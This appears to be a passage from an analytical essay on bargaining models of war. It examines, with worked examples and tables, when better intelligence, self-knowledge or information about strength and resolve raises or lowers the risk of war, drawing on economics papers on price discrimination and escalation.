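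Without an intelligence service, a pessimistic A faces no risk of war, so better intelligence can at most bring the risk back to zero. Even keeping the risk to 5% requires a precision of more than 93%. Few people would expect an agency to be that reliable about a foreign government's willingness to fight, because the government itself may not have decided.

A might try to reach that level by combining several weaker sources. Suppose each source has a precision of 70% and they make mistakes independently. With one source, the average war risk is 22.5%. With two, the risk falls to about 7%, because A makes the tough demand only when both report "irresolute". If they disagree, the reports cancel out and A returns to its prior belief of 75%. A third source raises the risk to about 16%, because it breaks the tie when the first two disagree, and A makes the tough demand if it reports "irresolute".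 A fourth source lowers the risk to about 6%, and a fifth raises it to 12%.

| Independent sources, each with a precision of 70% | Average war risk | Average payoff to A |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 22.5% | 0.569 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.577 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.585 |

So even a state whose intelligence is already good enough to act on can make war more likely by learning more. With three sources, A is better informed than with two, and it uses the third to catch irresolute rivals from which it would otherwise have demanded less. But the tougher demands needed to catch them sometimes lead to war. The risk of war shrinks towards zero as the number of sources grows, but unevenly.

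Another model gives the objection more support. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, study a strong state that suspects a weaker enemy of building a nuclear bomb. Like the service in the running example, the strong state's intelligence service has a known precision, and it reports whether there is a bomb. The weaker state can prove its innocence by opening its facilities to inspectors, but some governments would rather suffer an air strike than this humiliation. The strong state then decides whether to attack. It is eager to attack when its intelligence is less accurate, but more cautious when its intelligence is highly accurate, even if the service reports a bomb.

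The difference lies partly in how the weaker state responds. As the strong state's intelligence gets worse, the weaker state never becomes less likely to build the bomb, and over a considerable range of precision it becomes more likely to. Good intelligence therefore discourages the behaviour that would lead the strong state to attack. Jelnov and colleagues describe a related result by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who in 2014 analysed the American invasion of Iraq. If a strong state has highly capable intelligence and can wage a preventive war, its weaker rival does not try to arm. With poorer intelligence, the strong state may attack a rival that has no weapon and isn't building one. In both models better intelligence changes what the rival does, whereas A's spies can discover B's resolve but can't change it.

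Even in that setting, a correct report does not guarantee peace. Jelnov and colleagues find that the strong state can attack a weaker state that has not built a bomb but refuses inspection, even when the strong state's intelligence correctly indicates that there is no bomb. They compare this with Saddam Hussein, who did not fully cooperate with inspectors because, they argue, admitting that Iraq had no such weapons would have weakened him at home and in the Arab world. The strong state knows that its intelligence might be wrong, so a reassuring report may not prevent an attack.

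Gibilisco and colleagues study a third kind of model, in which a state can pay to learn its own strength in secret. They find that war is again most likely in the middle of the range, when learning is moderately expensive. When learning is so expensive that no state pays for it, there is no war.

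## Whether the average risk rises or only the risk after some reports

For the pessimistic A of the last section, having a mediocre intelligence service rather than none raises the risk of war averaged over every report the service might deliver. Fey's *Learning to Fight* disputes the standard view most directly, but its theorems only compare the risk of war after particular reports with the risk if no report had arrived. The risk can rise after some reports even when the service makes war rarer on average, and this is usually what happens in Fey's own example.

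### One piece of news about strength

Fey uses the same game as Reed, in which only B knows A's true chance of winning. A thinks this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The two sides' costs of war add up to C, which is less than the value of the prize. B fights if A's true chance of winning is below A's demand minus B's cost.

As before, A raises its demand until the gain from asking for slightly more equals the expected loss from the extra wars, each of which costs it C. Where that happens depends on the hazard rate, which measures how quickly A loses rivals as it asks for more, as a proportion of those that would still accept. (Statisticians use the same measure for death rates, where it is the rate of dying among people still alive.) If f(p) is the density of A's belief at a chance of winning p, and F(p) is the probability that the true chance is below p, the hazard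 rate is

h(p) = f(p) / (1 − F(p)),

and A stops where h(p) = 1/C. The value of p at that point is the cutoff. B fights if A's true chance is below the cutoff and accepts if it is above.

If A's chance of winning is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, h(p) is 1/(1 − p), so the cutoff and the risk of war are both 1 − C. If each side's cost of war is 0.1, C is 0.2 and the risk is 80%. A demands 0.9, and B refuses unless A's true chance of winning is above 80%. The risk is this high because A knows nothing about its chance of winning and its cost of war is low.

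Before making its demand, A now gets one piece of news. It might come from a skirmish, spies, or watching someone else's war. Fey mentions the 1982 air battles over Lebanon, which people took as a test of American aircraft against Soviet ones. The chance that the news is good equals A's true chance of winning, so if A would win 70% of the time, it gets good news 70% of the time.

Bad news lowers A's best guess from 50% to 33% and doubles the hazard rate at every point. The cutoff falls to 1 − 2C, and the risk of war becomes 1 − 4C², which is higher than the original 1 − C whenever C is below one quarter. If C is 0.2, A cuts its demand from 0.9 to 0.7, yet the risk rises from 80% to 84% because B is probably stronger than A had thought.

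Good news raises A's best guess to 67%. The cutoff becomes √(1 + C²) − C, and the risk is the cutoff squared. With C at 0.2, A demands 0.92 and the risk is 67%. Good news raises the risk above its no-news level only if C is above three quarters (and A's own cost is at least one quarter, which rules out some awkward cases). Because good and bad news are equally likely at the outset, Fey concludes that news has an even chance of making war more likely when costs are below one quarter or above three quarters.

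Growing uncertainty cannot explain the extra risk, because the variance of A's belief falls from 1/12 to 1/18 after either kind of news. Reed's result does not apply, because the news also moves A's best guess. If A's belief narrowed by the same amount but stayed flat and centred on 50%, the risk at C = 0.2 would fall from 80% to about 76%. The news instead makes A's belief lean to one side as it narrows. This changes the hazard rate, so two beliefs with the same variance can lead to very different demands.

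### The same crises with and without the news

Fey does not work out the average war risk, but it follows from the formulas. At C = 0.2 the risk is 80% without news, 84% after bad news and 67% after good news. Bad and good news are equally likely, so the average risk with news is about 76%. The news therefore makes war less likely overall, even though half the time it raises the risk A faces.

To find out which news causes wars, we have to compare the same crises with and without it. The 80% figure covers all crises, including those in which A is strong. Bad news mostly arrives when A is weak, and in the crises where it arrives, the old demand of 0.9 would have led to war 96% of the time. Bad news reduces that risk to 84%. Good news tends to arrive when A is strong, and in the crises where it arrives, it raises the risk from 64% to 67% because A asks for more.

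| News | Crises | Wars if A ignores the news | Wars if A acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50 | 48 | 42 |
| Good | 50 | 32 | 34 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 76 |

The bad-news result shows that a state can learn something alarming and that the sensible response may not remove all of the danger. It doesn't show that learning causes wars, just as finding a tumour on a scan doesn't show that the scan caused it, even though the patient is in more danger than the average patient. The wars that learning does cause in A's case follow good news, because, as in the last section, a reassuring report leads A to demand more.

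How the two effects balance depends on the cost of war. The table assumes that the two sides' costs are equal.

| Combined cost C | Risk without news | Risk after bad news | Risk after good news | Average risk with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 96% | 82% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 84% | 67% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0 | 32% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0 | 23% | 12% |
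| 0.95 | 5% | 0 | 18% | 9% |

News lowers the average risk of war until C reaches about 0.9 and raises it above that. Fey remarks that information is more likely to lead to more fighting when costs are low. That is true of the risk after bad news, but the average risk rises only when costs are high. When costs are low, A's initial demand is so tough that news can prevent many wars. When costs are high, A's initial demand is modest, so bad news can prevent almost no wars, while good news gives A a reason to demand more.

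The average risk can rise even when war costs far less than 95% of the prize, because the important quantity is the cost of war relative to how unsure A is. Suppose A knows that its chance of winning is between 35% and 65%, and the combined costs of war are 0.3. As in the earlier example based on Reed's model, A makes a safe demand of 0.55 and there is no war. Now A gets news, and the probability that the news is good rises steadily from 0 if A's true chance of winning is 35% to 1 if it is 65%. After bad news, A still demands 0.55. After good news, it demands about 0.67 and faces a 17% risk of war. The average risk of war rises from zero to about 9%.

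### Five reports, or fifty

The problem can persist when A gets more than one piece of news, although a defender of the standard view might expect it to disappear as A learns more. Fey lets A collect k pieces of news before making its demand, each independently good with a probability equal to A's true chance of winning. However many pieces A collects, if at least one is bad, there are costs of war low enough that war is more likely after that set of news than after none.

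For any number of reports k, there are costs at which every combination of reports except an unbroken run of good news leaves the risk higher. Before any reports arrive, the chance of such a run is 1/(k + 1), so the chance that the risk ends up higher is k/(k + 1). That is five in six for five reports and 98% for fifty.

Fey acknowledges that these costs might be tiny, so the paper gives a more concrete bound. If C is below (1/(k + 1)) raised to the power 1 + 1/k, there is a chance of at least 1/(k + 1) that the reports leave the risk higher than if A had received none. For five reports, the bound on C is about 0.12 and the chance is at least one in six, the probability that all five are bad.

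The average risk is again less alarming. Suppose C is 0.1, split equally, and A gets five reports. Without the reports, A demands 0.95 and the risk of war is 90%. Each number of good reports from zero to five is equally likely, and Fey's condition for A's best demand gives the following risks.

| Good reports out of five | Risk of war |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | just over 90% |
| 3 | 85% |
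| 4 | 76% |
| 5 | 61% |

So half the time A ends up with a higher risk of war than before, but the average over all six outcomes falls from 90% to about 84%. After five bad reports A cuts its demand to 0.45 and still has a 95% chance of war. If it had ignored the reports and demanded 0.95, the chance of peace would have been one in a million.

Fey also proves that, for any given costs of war, the risk goes to zero as the number of reports grows, because A's belief approaches the truth. This is compatible with the earlier theorems, which show that for any fixed number of reports, there is a cost of war low enough for those reports to raise the risk. A government can't learn from these theorems whether it can get enough reports to make the risk small.

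A lost battle can weaken an army as well as reveal that it is weak. To allow for this, Fey supposes that bad news multiplies A's chance of winning by a factor β, which is less than 1. The risk after bad news is then 1 − 4C²/β². Fey writes that this exceeds the risk without news when C is below β/4, but the formula implies that the limit should be β²/4. If a defeat cuts A's chance of winning by a fifth, bad news raises the risk only when C is below 0.16, compared with 0.25 when battles do not change the odds. The conclusion still holds, but for a narrower range of costs than Fey gives. It also holds when A can make two offers.

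### A range of resolve

The same kind of news can be about resolve. Suppose A has an even chance of winning and a cost of 0.1, so its war payoff is 0.4. B's war payoff is equally likely to be anything between 0.2, for the least resolute rival, and 0.4, for the most resolute. The chance that B is reported as "resolute" rises linearly from 0 at the bottom of this range to 1 at the top, so a rival three quarters of the way up appears resolute in three reports out of four.

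The most resolute rival will accept a demand of up to 0.6, and the least resolute up to 0.8. Let v be the position of the most resolute rival that accepts A's demand, on a scale from 0 (least resolute) to 1 (most resolute). The demand is then 0.8 − 0.2v, and if the rival accepts it, A gets 0.4 − 0.2v more than it would by fighting.

Without a report, the chance that B accepts is v, so A's expected payoff is

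0.4 + v(0.4 − 0.2v).

This rises all the way to v = 1. A therefore makes the safe demand of 0.6, and there is no war.

After a report of "resolute", A puts more weight on the top of the range. The chance of acceptance is then v², and A has even more reason to play safe.

After a report of "irresolute", the belief leans towards the bottom, and the chance of acceptance is 1 − (1 − v)². A's expected payoff is

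0.4 + [1 − (1 − v)²](0.4 − 0.2v).

The slope of this expression is 0.8 − 1.6v + 0.6v², which is zero at v = 2/3, so A demands 0.8 − 0.2 × 2/3, or about 0.67. Rivals in the top third of the range refuse, and after this report the chance that B is one of them is (1/3)², or 1/9. Half of all reports are "irresolute", so the average war risk rises from zero to 1/18, or about 5.6%.

The most resolute rivals are almost never reported as irresolute, so after such a report A can ask for slightly more than 0.6 at almost no risk. A keeps raising its demand until the added risk offsets the added gain. It would do this whatever its own cost of war, as long as its demand without a report was safe.

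Changing A's cost of war shows where the effect reverses. In every row, the risk after a report of "resolute" is zero.

| A's cost of war | Risk without a report | Risk after "irresolute" | Average risk with reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 7% | 3.5% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 11% | 5.6% |
| 0.075 | 6.3% | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| 0.05 | 12.5% | 14.4% | 7.2% |

Reports raise the average war risk if A's cost is above about 0.075 and lower it if the cost is below that. With a cost of 0.05, A would gamble without a report, but a report of "resolute" stops it. The reports are equally accurate in every row. The average can therefore rise when A would otherwise have made a safe demand or one with only a small risk. The same is true of strength, as the example with odds between 35% and 65% shows.

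### What sellers learn about buyers

Economists have studied almost the same problem in pricing. A seller that does not know what a customer would pay has to choose between a low price that everyone accepts and a high one that some refuse. If the seller learns something about its customers, it can charge different groups different prices, which is called third-degree price discrimination. In the war game, A is the seller, its demand is the price, and a war is a lost sale. A's war payoff corresponds to the seller's cost of supplying the good, because A gives it up by making a deal.

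Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) show in *The Limits of Price Discrimination* how a seller's information about its customers can affect what each side gains. Customers cannot do worse than not buying, the seller cannot do worse than it would by charging everyone the best single price, and their combined gains cannot exceed the total available from trade. Every outcome within these three limits can result from some information the seller might have. The result carries over to uncertainty about resolve because A's war payoff is the same whichever rival it faces, just as the seller's cost is the same for every customer.

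An earlier version of the paper, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), also works out how far sales can fall when the seller learns more. A fall in sales translates into a rise in the average war risk. In the last section's example, where A was 75% sure that B was resolute and made the safe demand, the formula gives a maximum average war risk of 50%. The most harmful service would report every irresolute rival correctly and mistake two thirds of the resolute ones for irresolute. In 75 of 100 crises, A would receive a report of "irresolute" and be just willing to make the tough demand. Only 25 of those reports would be correct, and the other 50 rivals would fight. The services considered earlier, which were equally accurate about both kinds of rival, never raised the average risk above 30% at that prior belief.

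If A starts out only 40% sure that B is resolute, the same formula gives a maximum risk of 40%, the same risk A runs without a report.

With more than two kinds of rival, the average risk of war can rise a lot even if A was already making demands that some rivals refuse. The paper's example has five kinds of customer in equal numbers. For war, suppose the five kinds of rival would give A at most 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units more than it expects from fighting. Without reports, A does best by demanding 3. The two most resolute kinds refuse, so 40 of every 100 crises end in war, and A gains 180 units in total from the other 60.

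Suppose that A's service sorts the crises into two groups. One contains all 20 rivals that would give up 4 units, mixed with about 24 of the more resolute ones. The other contains all 20 that would give up 5, mixed with the remaining 36 or so. A can do no better than demand 4 from the first group and 5 from the second. Only 40 rivals accept, so the number of wars rises from 40 to 60. A gains 80 units from the first group and 100 from the second, for the same total of 180 as before.

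A different way of sorting the same rivals leads A to demand 1 unit in 40 crises, 2 in another 40 and 3 in the last 20, and every rival accepts. A's gain is still 180. One service adds 20 wars and another prevents 40, and A has no reason to prefer either of them to having no service at all. (A is indifferent between some demands in these examples, but a slight change to the reports would give it a strict reason to choose as described.)

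Kuwahara's *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026) found a mistake in a secondary claim of the original paper. The paper claims that any information a seller has can be reduced to one group of customers for each price, but this fails when the groups for two different prices would contain the same mix of customers. The main result stands, and the mistake does not affect the examples here.

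If A is unsure about strength, its war payoff depends on which rival it faces, so A resembles a seller whose costs depend on who is buying. Insurers are an example, because the customers most eager to buy may be the most expensive to cover. Kartik and Zhong (2023) prove in *Lemonade from Lemons* that the same three limits are the only ones in this case too, provided that the buyer knows what the good is worth to it. B meets this condition because it knows the true odds.

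Their theorem applies directly to the risk of war, because every war over an unknown balance of strength destroys the same amount, the two sides' combined costs. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning is between 20% and 80%, A's cost is 0.1 and B's is 0.2. Without reports, the risk of war is 50%. By the theorem, information about A's chance of winning could move the average risk to anywhere between zero and 75%. Reports like Fey's lower it, but the logic of bargaining doesn't guarantee that a real intelligence service would deliver such reports.

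The effect of information can go either way, so Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh (2025), in *Good Data and Bad Data*, look for cases where it always goes the same way, whatever the seller already knows and whatever it learns next. In the setting that Bergemann and colleagues studied, the effect has no fixed direction. But Farboodi and colleagues also consider a seller that can learn which group a customer belongs to, though never exactly what that customer would pay. A spy service may be in a similar position if it can find out who sits in a rival's cabinet but not what the cabinet will decide.

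For some families of demand curves, such as straight lines that are not too far apart, more information of this limited kind always reduces the combined gains of buyer and seller. The economist A. C. Pigou showed in 1920 that a seller who splits a market with such demand curves in two sells the same quantity as before, but some of the goods go to people who value them less. The equivalent for states would be an intelligence service that leaves the average war risk unchanged but shifts the wars towards rivals that lose more by fighting, so the total damage could grow.

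Basak (2024), in *Social Value of Public Information in Bargaining*, reaches a similarly discouraging result in a different game, where each side is unsure how committed the other is to its position and they waste time holding out against each other. Better public information about the weaker bargainer makes no difference to their combined welfare on average, and better information about the stronger one lowers it. Information can raise their combined welfare only if it might reverse which of them is stronger. In the game between A and B, a report too weak to change A's demand is harmless, but in Basak's game information too weak to reverse which side is stronger can still leave the two sides worse off.

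## Whether it matters who learns, and what they learn

In most of the examples so far, A learns something about B. But a government can also learn about itself, for instance by holding secret exercises or by privately testing how its public would take a war, and people who call for better information seldom say whose information they mean. It also matters what the information concerns. Resolve affects only its owner's payoff from war, whereas military strength affects both sides' payoffs. (Economists call the first case private values and the second common values.)

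### Resolve and strength

A rival whose strength is private information can respond to every demand in the same way as one whose resolve is private information. In the running example, an irresolute B accepts any demand up to 0.85 and a resolute B accepts nothing above 0.55. Suppose instead that both sides know B's cost of war is 0.2, but only B knows whether it is weak, with a 35% chance of winning, or strong, with a 65% chance. Its war payoff is again 0.15 or 0.45, so it accepts demands up to the same two limits.

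The two cases differ in what A gets from a war. When A is unsure of B's resolve, it expects 0.4 from fighting either type. When A is unsure of B's strength, it expects 0.55 from fighting a weak B and 0.25 from fighting a strong one, and only a strong B refuses the tough demand. A therefore loses 0.30 instead of 0.15 when that demand fails, which equals its gain when the demand succeeds. Its threshold is 50% instead of two thirds, as in the earlier game with a weak and a strong B. *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining* (Leventoğlu 2022) gives the general formula, which is the gap between B's two possible chances of winning, divided by the sum of that gap and both sides' costs of war.

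Suppose A starts out 60% sure that it faces the tougher type, and its intelligence service identifies either type correctly 70% of the time. A reassuring report lowers that belief to 39%, and A makes the tough demand. An alarming report raises it to 78%, and A plays safe. War breaks out in 18 of every 100 crises, when the rival is the tougher type but the report is reassuring.

| What A does not know | A's demand without reports | War risk without reports | Average war risk with reports |
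|---|---|---|---|
| B's resolve | tough | 60% | 18% |
| B's strength | safe | 0 | 18% |

The same intelligence service prevents 42 wars in the first case and causes 18 in the second. A is more cautious when the unknown is B's strength, so before receiving intelligence it makes the safe demand over a wider range of beliefs. Intelligence can therefore embolden it in more situations.

In *Rational Quagmires*, Krainin, Thomas and Wiseman model a civil war in which a government is unsure how strong a weaker rebel force is. Reducing that uncertainty may also make war more likely. A state can also be unsure how much of its territory a rival wants to conquer. In *Slow to Learn*, Spaniel and Bils (2018) find that with a take-it-or-leave-it demand, this third kind of uncertainty works exactly like uncertainty about the odds of victory.

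### Learning one's own resolve

A government may not know how much war its own public would tolerate. Gibilisco and colleagues note that American administrations privately tried to gauge this before the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

In the running example, suppose A's own cost of war is either 0 or 0.2, with equal probability. If A doesn't know which, it acts on the average of 0.1 and its threshold is two thirds, as before. The threshold rises to 86% if A learns that its cost is 0, and falls to 55% if A learns that it is 0.2. When A is 60% sure that B is resolute, learning its own cost halves the war risk, from 60% to 30%, because A stops gambling if the cost is 0.2. When A is 75% sure, learning its cost raises the risk from zero to 37.5%, because A starts to gamble if the cost is 0.

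In Gibilisco and colleagues' model of secret learning, the state that receives a demand can spend resources beforehand to learn its own strength or resolve. The state making the demand does not know whether its rival has tried. One of their examples is Russia's 1999 Zapad exercise, which served partly to assess how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be.

In the last section, B's resolve ranged from a war payoff of 0.2 to one of 0.4, and A expected 0.4 from a war. Suppose that B now has to spend resources to find out where it falls in that range.

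If A is sure that B has not investigated its own resolve, A demands 0.7. B expects 0.3 on average from fighting, so it is just willing to accept the remaining 0.3, and there is no war. But this demand also gives B the strongest reason to investigate. Half the time, B would learn that fighting is worth more than 0.3 to it, by an average of 0.05, and it would fight. Investigating is therefore worth 0.025 to B. If A had demanded only 0.64, B would have fought only if its resolve was in the top fifth of the range, where it would gain an average of 0.02, so investigating would have been worth just 0.004. Demanding everything an uninformed B would concede leaves B indifferent between accepting and fighting, which is when a little more knowledge is most likely to change its decision.

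If looking costs B less than 0.025, A can't safely keep demanding 0.7, since B would look and then refuse half the time. A could lower its demand to 0.6, which even the most resolute B accepts. But then B would have no reason to look, and A would do better by demanding 0.7 again. In equilibrium, B looks only some of the time and A demands something between 0.6 and 0.7.

| Cost to B of learning its resolve | A's demand | Chance that B learns | Average war risk |
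|---|---|---|---|
| almost nothing | 0.60 | almost 100% | almost 0 |
| 0.004 | 0.64 | 71% | 14% |
| 0.009 | 0.66 | 63% | 19% |
| 0.016 | 0.68 | 56% | 22% |
| just under 0.025 | 0.70 | 50% | 25% |
| over 0.025 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

As learning becomes more expensive, B does less of it, which on its own would mean fewer wars. But when B learns less often, A demands more because doing so is less risky, and B is then more likely to refuse if it has learned. Gibilisco and colleagues prove that the tougher demand always outweighs the reduced learning when uncertainty is small relative to the costs of war. The risk of war therefore peaks just before learning becomes too expensive for B to do at all. With the values from one of their illustrations, their formulas give a risk of 17% when learning is cheap, rising to 33% as it becomes more expensive, then dropping to zero once B stops learning.

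At that peak, B's average payoff, net of the cost of learning, is 0.3, the same as when it cannot learn. A's payoff falls from 0.70 to 0.625, so A bears the whole loss from the wars. When A learned instead, its reports left A better off and irresolute rivals worse off.

### A demand meant for a better-informed rival

In that example, A asks for less when B may have learned its resolve. But if uncertainty is large relative to the costs of war, A asks for more. Suppose war costs each side 0.1 and B's strength is unknown, with its chance of winning equally likely to be anything from 20% to 80%. If B has not learned its strength, it expects 0.4 from fighting and accepts any demand up to 0.6. If A knows that B has learned its strength, A's best demand is 0.7. Informed rivals vary so widely in strength that a smaller demand would persuade few more of them to accept, and A would get less from every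 rival that would have accepted 0.7.

B always refuses a demand for 0.7 if it is uninformed, because accepting would leave it with 0.3. If it is informed, it accepts a third of the time, when it has found out that it is weak.

If learning costs B between about 0.033 and 0.075, B learns 96% of the time and A varies unpredictably between demanding 0.55 and 0.7. Occasionally A demands 0.7 when B hasn't learned, and they fight, although a demand of 0.55 would have left both better off than the war they expected. Gibilisco and colleagues describe A as triggering such wars "accidentally". B can't prevent them by admitting that it hasn't learned, because an informed B would say the same to get the smaller demand.

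In this example the accidents add little to the risk of war. The risk is 67% when the cost of learning is low enough that B always learns. It rises to 68% just after B begins to stay ignorant some of the time, falls to 48% as A shifts to the smaller demand, and drops to zero when the cost of learning exceeds 0.075. In an illustration from Gibilisco and colleagues, the corresponding rise is from 74% to about 80%.

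Here B's knowledge prevents wars. If A is going to demand 0.7, an ignorant B will certainly fight, but an informed B may discover that it is too weak to. Greater uncertainty can therefore make war less likely, because it gives B more reason to learn. If B goes from sometimes learning to always learning, accidental wars no longer happen and the risk of war falls.

Gibilisco and colleagues find that more uncertainty lowers the risk of war only when uncertainty is high and at least partly about B's own cost of war. If it is entirely about B's strength, more uncertainty never lowers the risk. In that case, only a weak B would be undecided about accepting a very tough demand, and A does well in a war against a weak B, so A has less reason to moderate its demand. A's demand therefore rises quickly as uncertainty grows. B becomes less likely to discover anything that would persuade it to accept,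 and learning loses its value. If the uncertainty is about B's cost, war is worth the same to A whatever that cost is. A's demand then rises more slowly, and learning becomes more valuable to B.

The conditions are stricter than they sound. In one of the paper's illustrations, B wins with a probability of 60%, its cost of war averages 0.1, A's cost is 0.05, and learning costs B 0.05. The risk of war falls, from 71% to 67%, when the range of B's possible war payoffs reaches a width of 0.9. B's cost of war could then be anywhere from −0.35 to 0.55. A negative cost means B would value the fighting itself, perhaps because a war would rescue its leaders politically at home.

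In general, the formulas imply that the drop occurs only when the range is so wide that the war payoffs of A and the most resolute B add up to more than 1, so that no division of the province could satisfy both. Greater uncertainty can therefore make peace more likely in this model, but only when some wars are unavoidable.

### A contest of endurance

Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study a confrontation in which two similar parties escalate step by step, and each decides how far to go before it gives in. Neither makes a demand. The longer they hold out, the greater the danger of a disaster that neither controls. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of pressure a "threat that leaves something to chance". The first to concede gets a payoff of 1, and its rival gets 1 plus the value it places on winning. If disaster comes first, both get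 nothing.

Each party has only an estimate of what prevailing would be worth to it, such as the value of a disputed strait minus the costs of holding it. Sorokin and Winter prove that when both estimates become more accurate without becoming higher on average, the chance of a peaceful end rises, and so does each party's expected payoff. If each party's benefit from prevailing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of peace is 80% when neither party knows more than the average and 87% when each knows its own benefit exactly. If the range is 0 to 10, the chance rises from 29% to 53%.

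A party concedes sooner if it learns it has little to gain, and holds out longer if it learns it has a lot to gain. On average, each party still plans to run exactly as much risk as before. But the confrontation ends as soon as either side concedes, so the risk they actually run depends on the less determined party, and in these examples the expected amount of that risk falls by a third.

Higher stakes, by contrast, make peace less likely. In one of the paper's examples, where each party knows its own benefit, raising the average benefit from one half to two thirds lowers the chance of peace from 87% to 81%. Both parties end up worse off even though each has more to win.

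This is consistent with the argument about tougher demands, in which A learns about B and uses the knowledge to ask for more. In Sorokin and Winter's game, the parties' stakes are independent, so neither learns anything about the other, and they can't ask for more because each can only hold out or give in.

Self-knowledge brings peace here, though it brought war when B learned its own resolve, because its effect depends on what each party would have done without it. An ignorant B facing a demand of 0.7 was going to accept, so learning that it was irresolute changed nothing, and learning that it was resolute started a war. In a contest of endurance, both parties were going to run some risk anyway, so the confrontation becomes safer when one of them learns that it has little at stake. Likewise, when an ignorant B was going to refuse a demand, learning that it was irresolute made war less likely.

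Sorokin and Winter also find that when two parties start out equally well informed, a small improvement in one side's information raises the chance of peace by half as much as the same improvement on both sides. When one side starts out better informed than the other, a one-sided improvement can lower the chance of peace.

To show this, they begin with two parties that each know their own benefit, a number between 0 and 1. In this case the chance of peace is 87%. They then make one party's information steadily worse. At first peace becomes slightly less likely. But when that party knows little more than that its benefit is about a half, it gives in almost at once against most opponents, and the chance of peace is over 99.99%. If this party learned its benefit exactly, it would hold out when it had a lot to gain, and the chance of peace would fall back to 87%.

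In numerical searches, Sorokin and Winter found no case where a large improvement on one side does harm when the two sides start out equal, but they have not proved that none exists. Their game also has several possible equilibria, and they choose among them by assuming that each party has a tiny chance of being the kind that never concedes. They make no claim about benefits that the parties share, such as the amount of oil in a disputed field, where one side could infer something about the other's estimate from its own.

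### When A knows who would win

So far, only B's strength has been secret, and B has known it or has been able to find out. A may instead be the one that knows the balance of power. Its demand can then reveal what it knows, which changes what B is willing to accept. (If A's secret were only its own resolve, B could ignore it, because A's resolve does not affect what B would get from a war.)

Leventoğlu analyses this case for a state powerful enough to set the rules of the negotiation. With the same numbers as before, the costs of war are 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, and A's chance of winning is either 65% or 35%. B would accept a demand of 0.85 if it knew that A was strong, and 0.55 if it knew that A was weak. A weak A would therefore like B to believe that it is strong.

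A strong A can distinguish itself only by doing something a weak A would not copy, and it can do this by accepting a risk of war. Suppose a demand of 0.85 leads to war half the time. A weak A that made this demand would get 0.85 if B accepted and its war payoff of 0.25 if B fought, an average of 0.55. That is no better than the safe demand, so a weak A makes the safe demand, and B can infer that anyone demanding 0.85 is strong. B is then indifferent between accepting and fighting, so it is willing to fight half the time. The strong A gets 0.70 on average, less than the 0.85 it could have had if B had known it was strong.

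Alternatively, both types of A can make the same moderate demand. B learns nothing from it and accepts it based on B's average prospects against the two types. A strong A prefers this when B already thinks A is probably strong, because the moderate demand is then nearly as large as the one A would have to risk a war for. In this example, the strong A's preference changes when B puts the probability that A is strong at 50%.

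Leventoğlu compares an informed A with an informed B, and the same numbers show how much depends on which of them has the knowledge.

| Who knows the balance of power | War risk if A is strong with probability 30% | War risk if A is strong with probability 70% |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 |
| only B | 0 | 30% |
| only A | 15% | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

If B knows the balance and A is probably strong, a spy who tells A the truth removes a 30% risk of war. If neither side knows the balance and A is probably weak, the same spy creates a 15% risk. In the "only B" row, wars happen because A gambles on a larger share. In the "only A" row, A knows exactly which rival it faces and risks war to prove its strength, which works only if B knows that A is informed.

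The last table brings the cases together, with the effect of better information on the average risk of war.

| Who learns | What they learn | Effect on the average risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| A | B's resolve | can rise if A would otherwise play safe; falls or stays the same in the two-type game if A would gamble |
| A | B's strength | same pattern, but A plays safe over a wider range of beliefs; Fey and Krainin and colleagues find that the danger can rise |
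| A | its own resolve | can rise if A would otherwise play safe, and fall if it would gamble |
| B, in secret | its own resolve or strength | rises from zero if B would otherwise accept; highest when learning is moderately expensive (Gibilisco and colleagues) |
| B, in secret | its own resolve or strength, when A's demand is too tough for an ignorant B | falls, because B may find that it should accept |
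| both sides in a contest of endurance | each its own stakes | falls if the two are similar and their stakes independent (Sorokin and Winter) |
| one side in a contest of endurance | its own stakes | falls after a small improvement from an equal start; can rise from an unequal one |
| A | the balance of power, which B does not know | rises from zero if A is probably weak; stays at zero if A is probably strong (Leventoğlu) |

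## Whether the result depends on a single take-it-or-leave-it demand

In most of the examples so far, A demands a share of the province and B can only accept what is left or fight. A critic can fairly object that this set-up produces the result. It lets A claim everything the two sides save by avoiding war, which is why A gains so much from identifying an irresolute rival. B also cannot respond to a demand for 0.85 by proposing a smaller share for A, whereas governments in a real crisis can make a counteroffer, call in a mediator, or retaliate in ways that fall short of war. If the danger came only from the rigid procedure, better intelligence would be safe wherever diplomacy is more flexible.

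### Rules that make the reports harmless

Suppose A and B let an arbitrator settle the dispute, and the arbitrator always awards half of the province to each. A gets 0.5, compared with 0.4 from a war. B also gets 0.5, compared with 0.45 from a war if it is resolute and 0.15 if it is irresolute. Both sides prefer the award to fighting, and better intelligence about B cannot change this, because B's resolve does not affect what A would get from a war. The same is true of any fixed award that gives A between 0.4 and 0.55.

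The reports are just as harmless if B makes the take-it-or-leave-it demand. Both types of B ask for 0.6, and A accepts the remaining 0.4. If a coin toss decides who makes the demand, the reports are dangerous only when A wins the toss. The table shows what happens when A starts out 75% sure that B is resolute and gets reports with a precision of 80%.

| Rule | War risk without reports | Average war risk with reports | A's payoff without reports | A's payoff with reports |
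|---|---|---|---|---|
| A makes the demand | 0 | 15% | 0.55 | 0.5875 |
| A coin toss decides who makes it | 0 | 7.5% | 0.475 | 0.494 |
| B makes the demand | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fixed even split | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An even split would prevent more wars if A started out only 40% sure that B was resolute. If A made the tough demand without intelligence, 40 crises in 100 would end in war, and an intelligence service with a precision of 80% would cut that to 8. The even split would prevent every war. But A would get 0.5 instead of the 0.67 it expects from the tough demand, so it would have little reason to agree to the rule.

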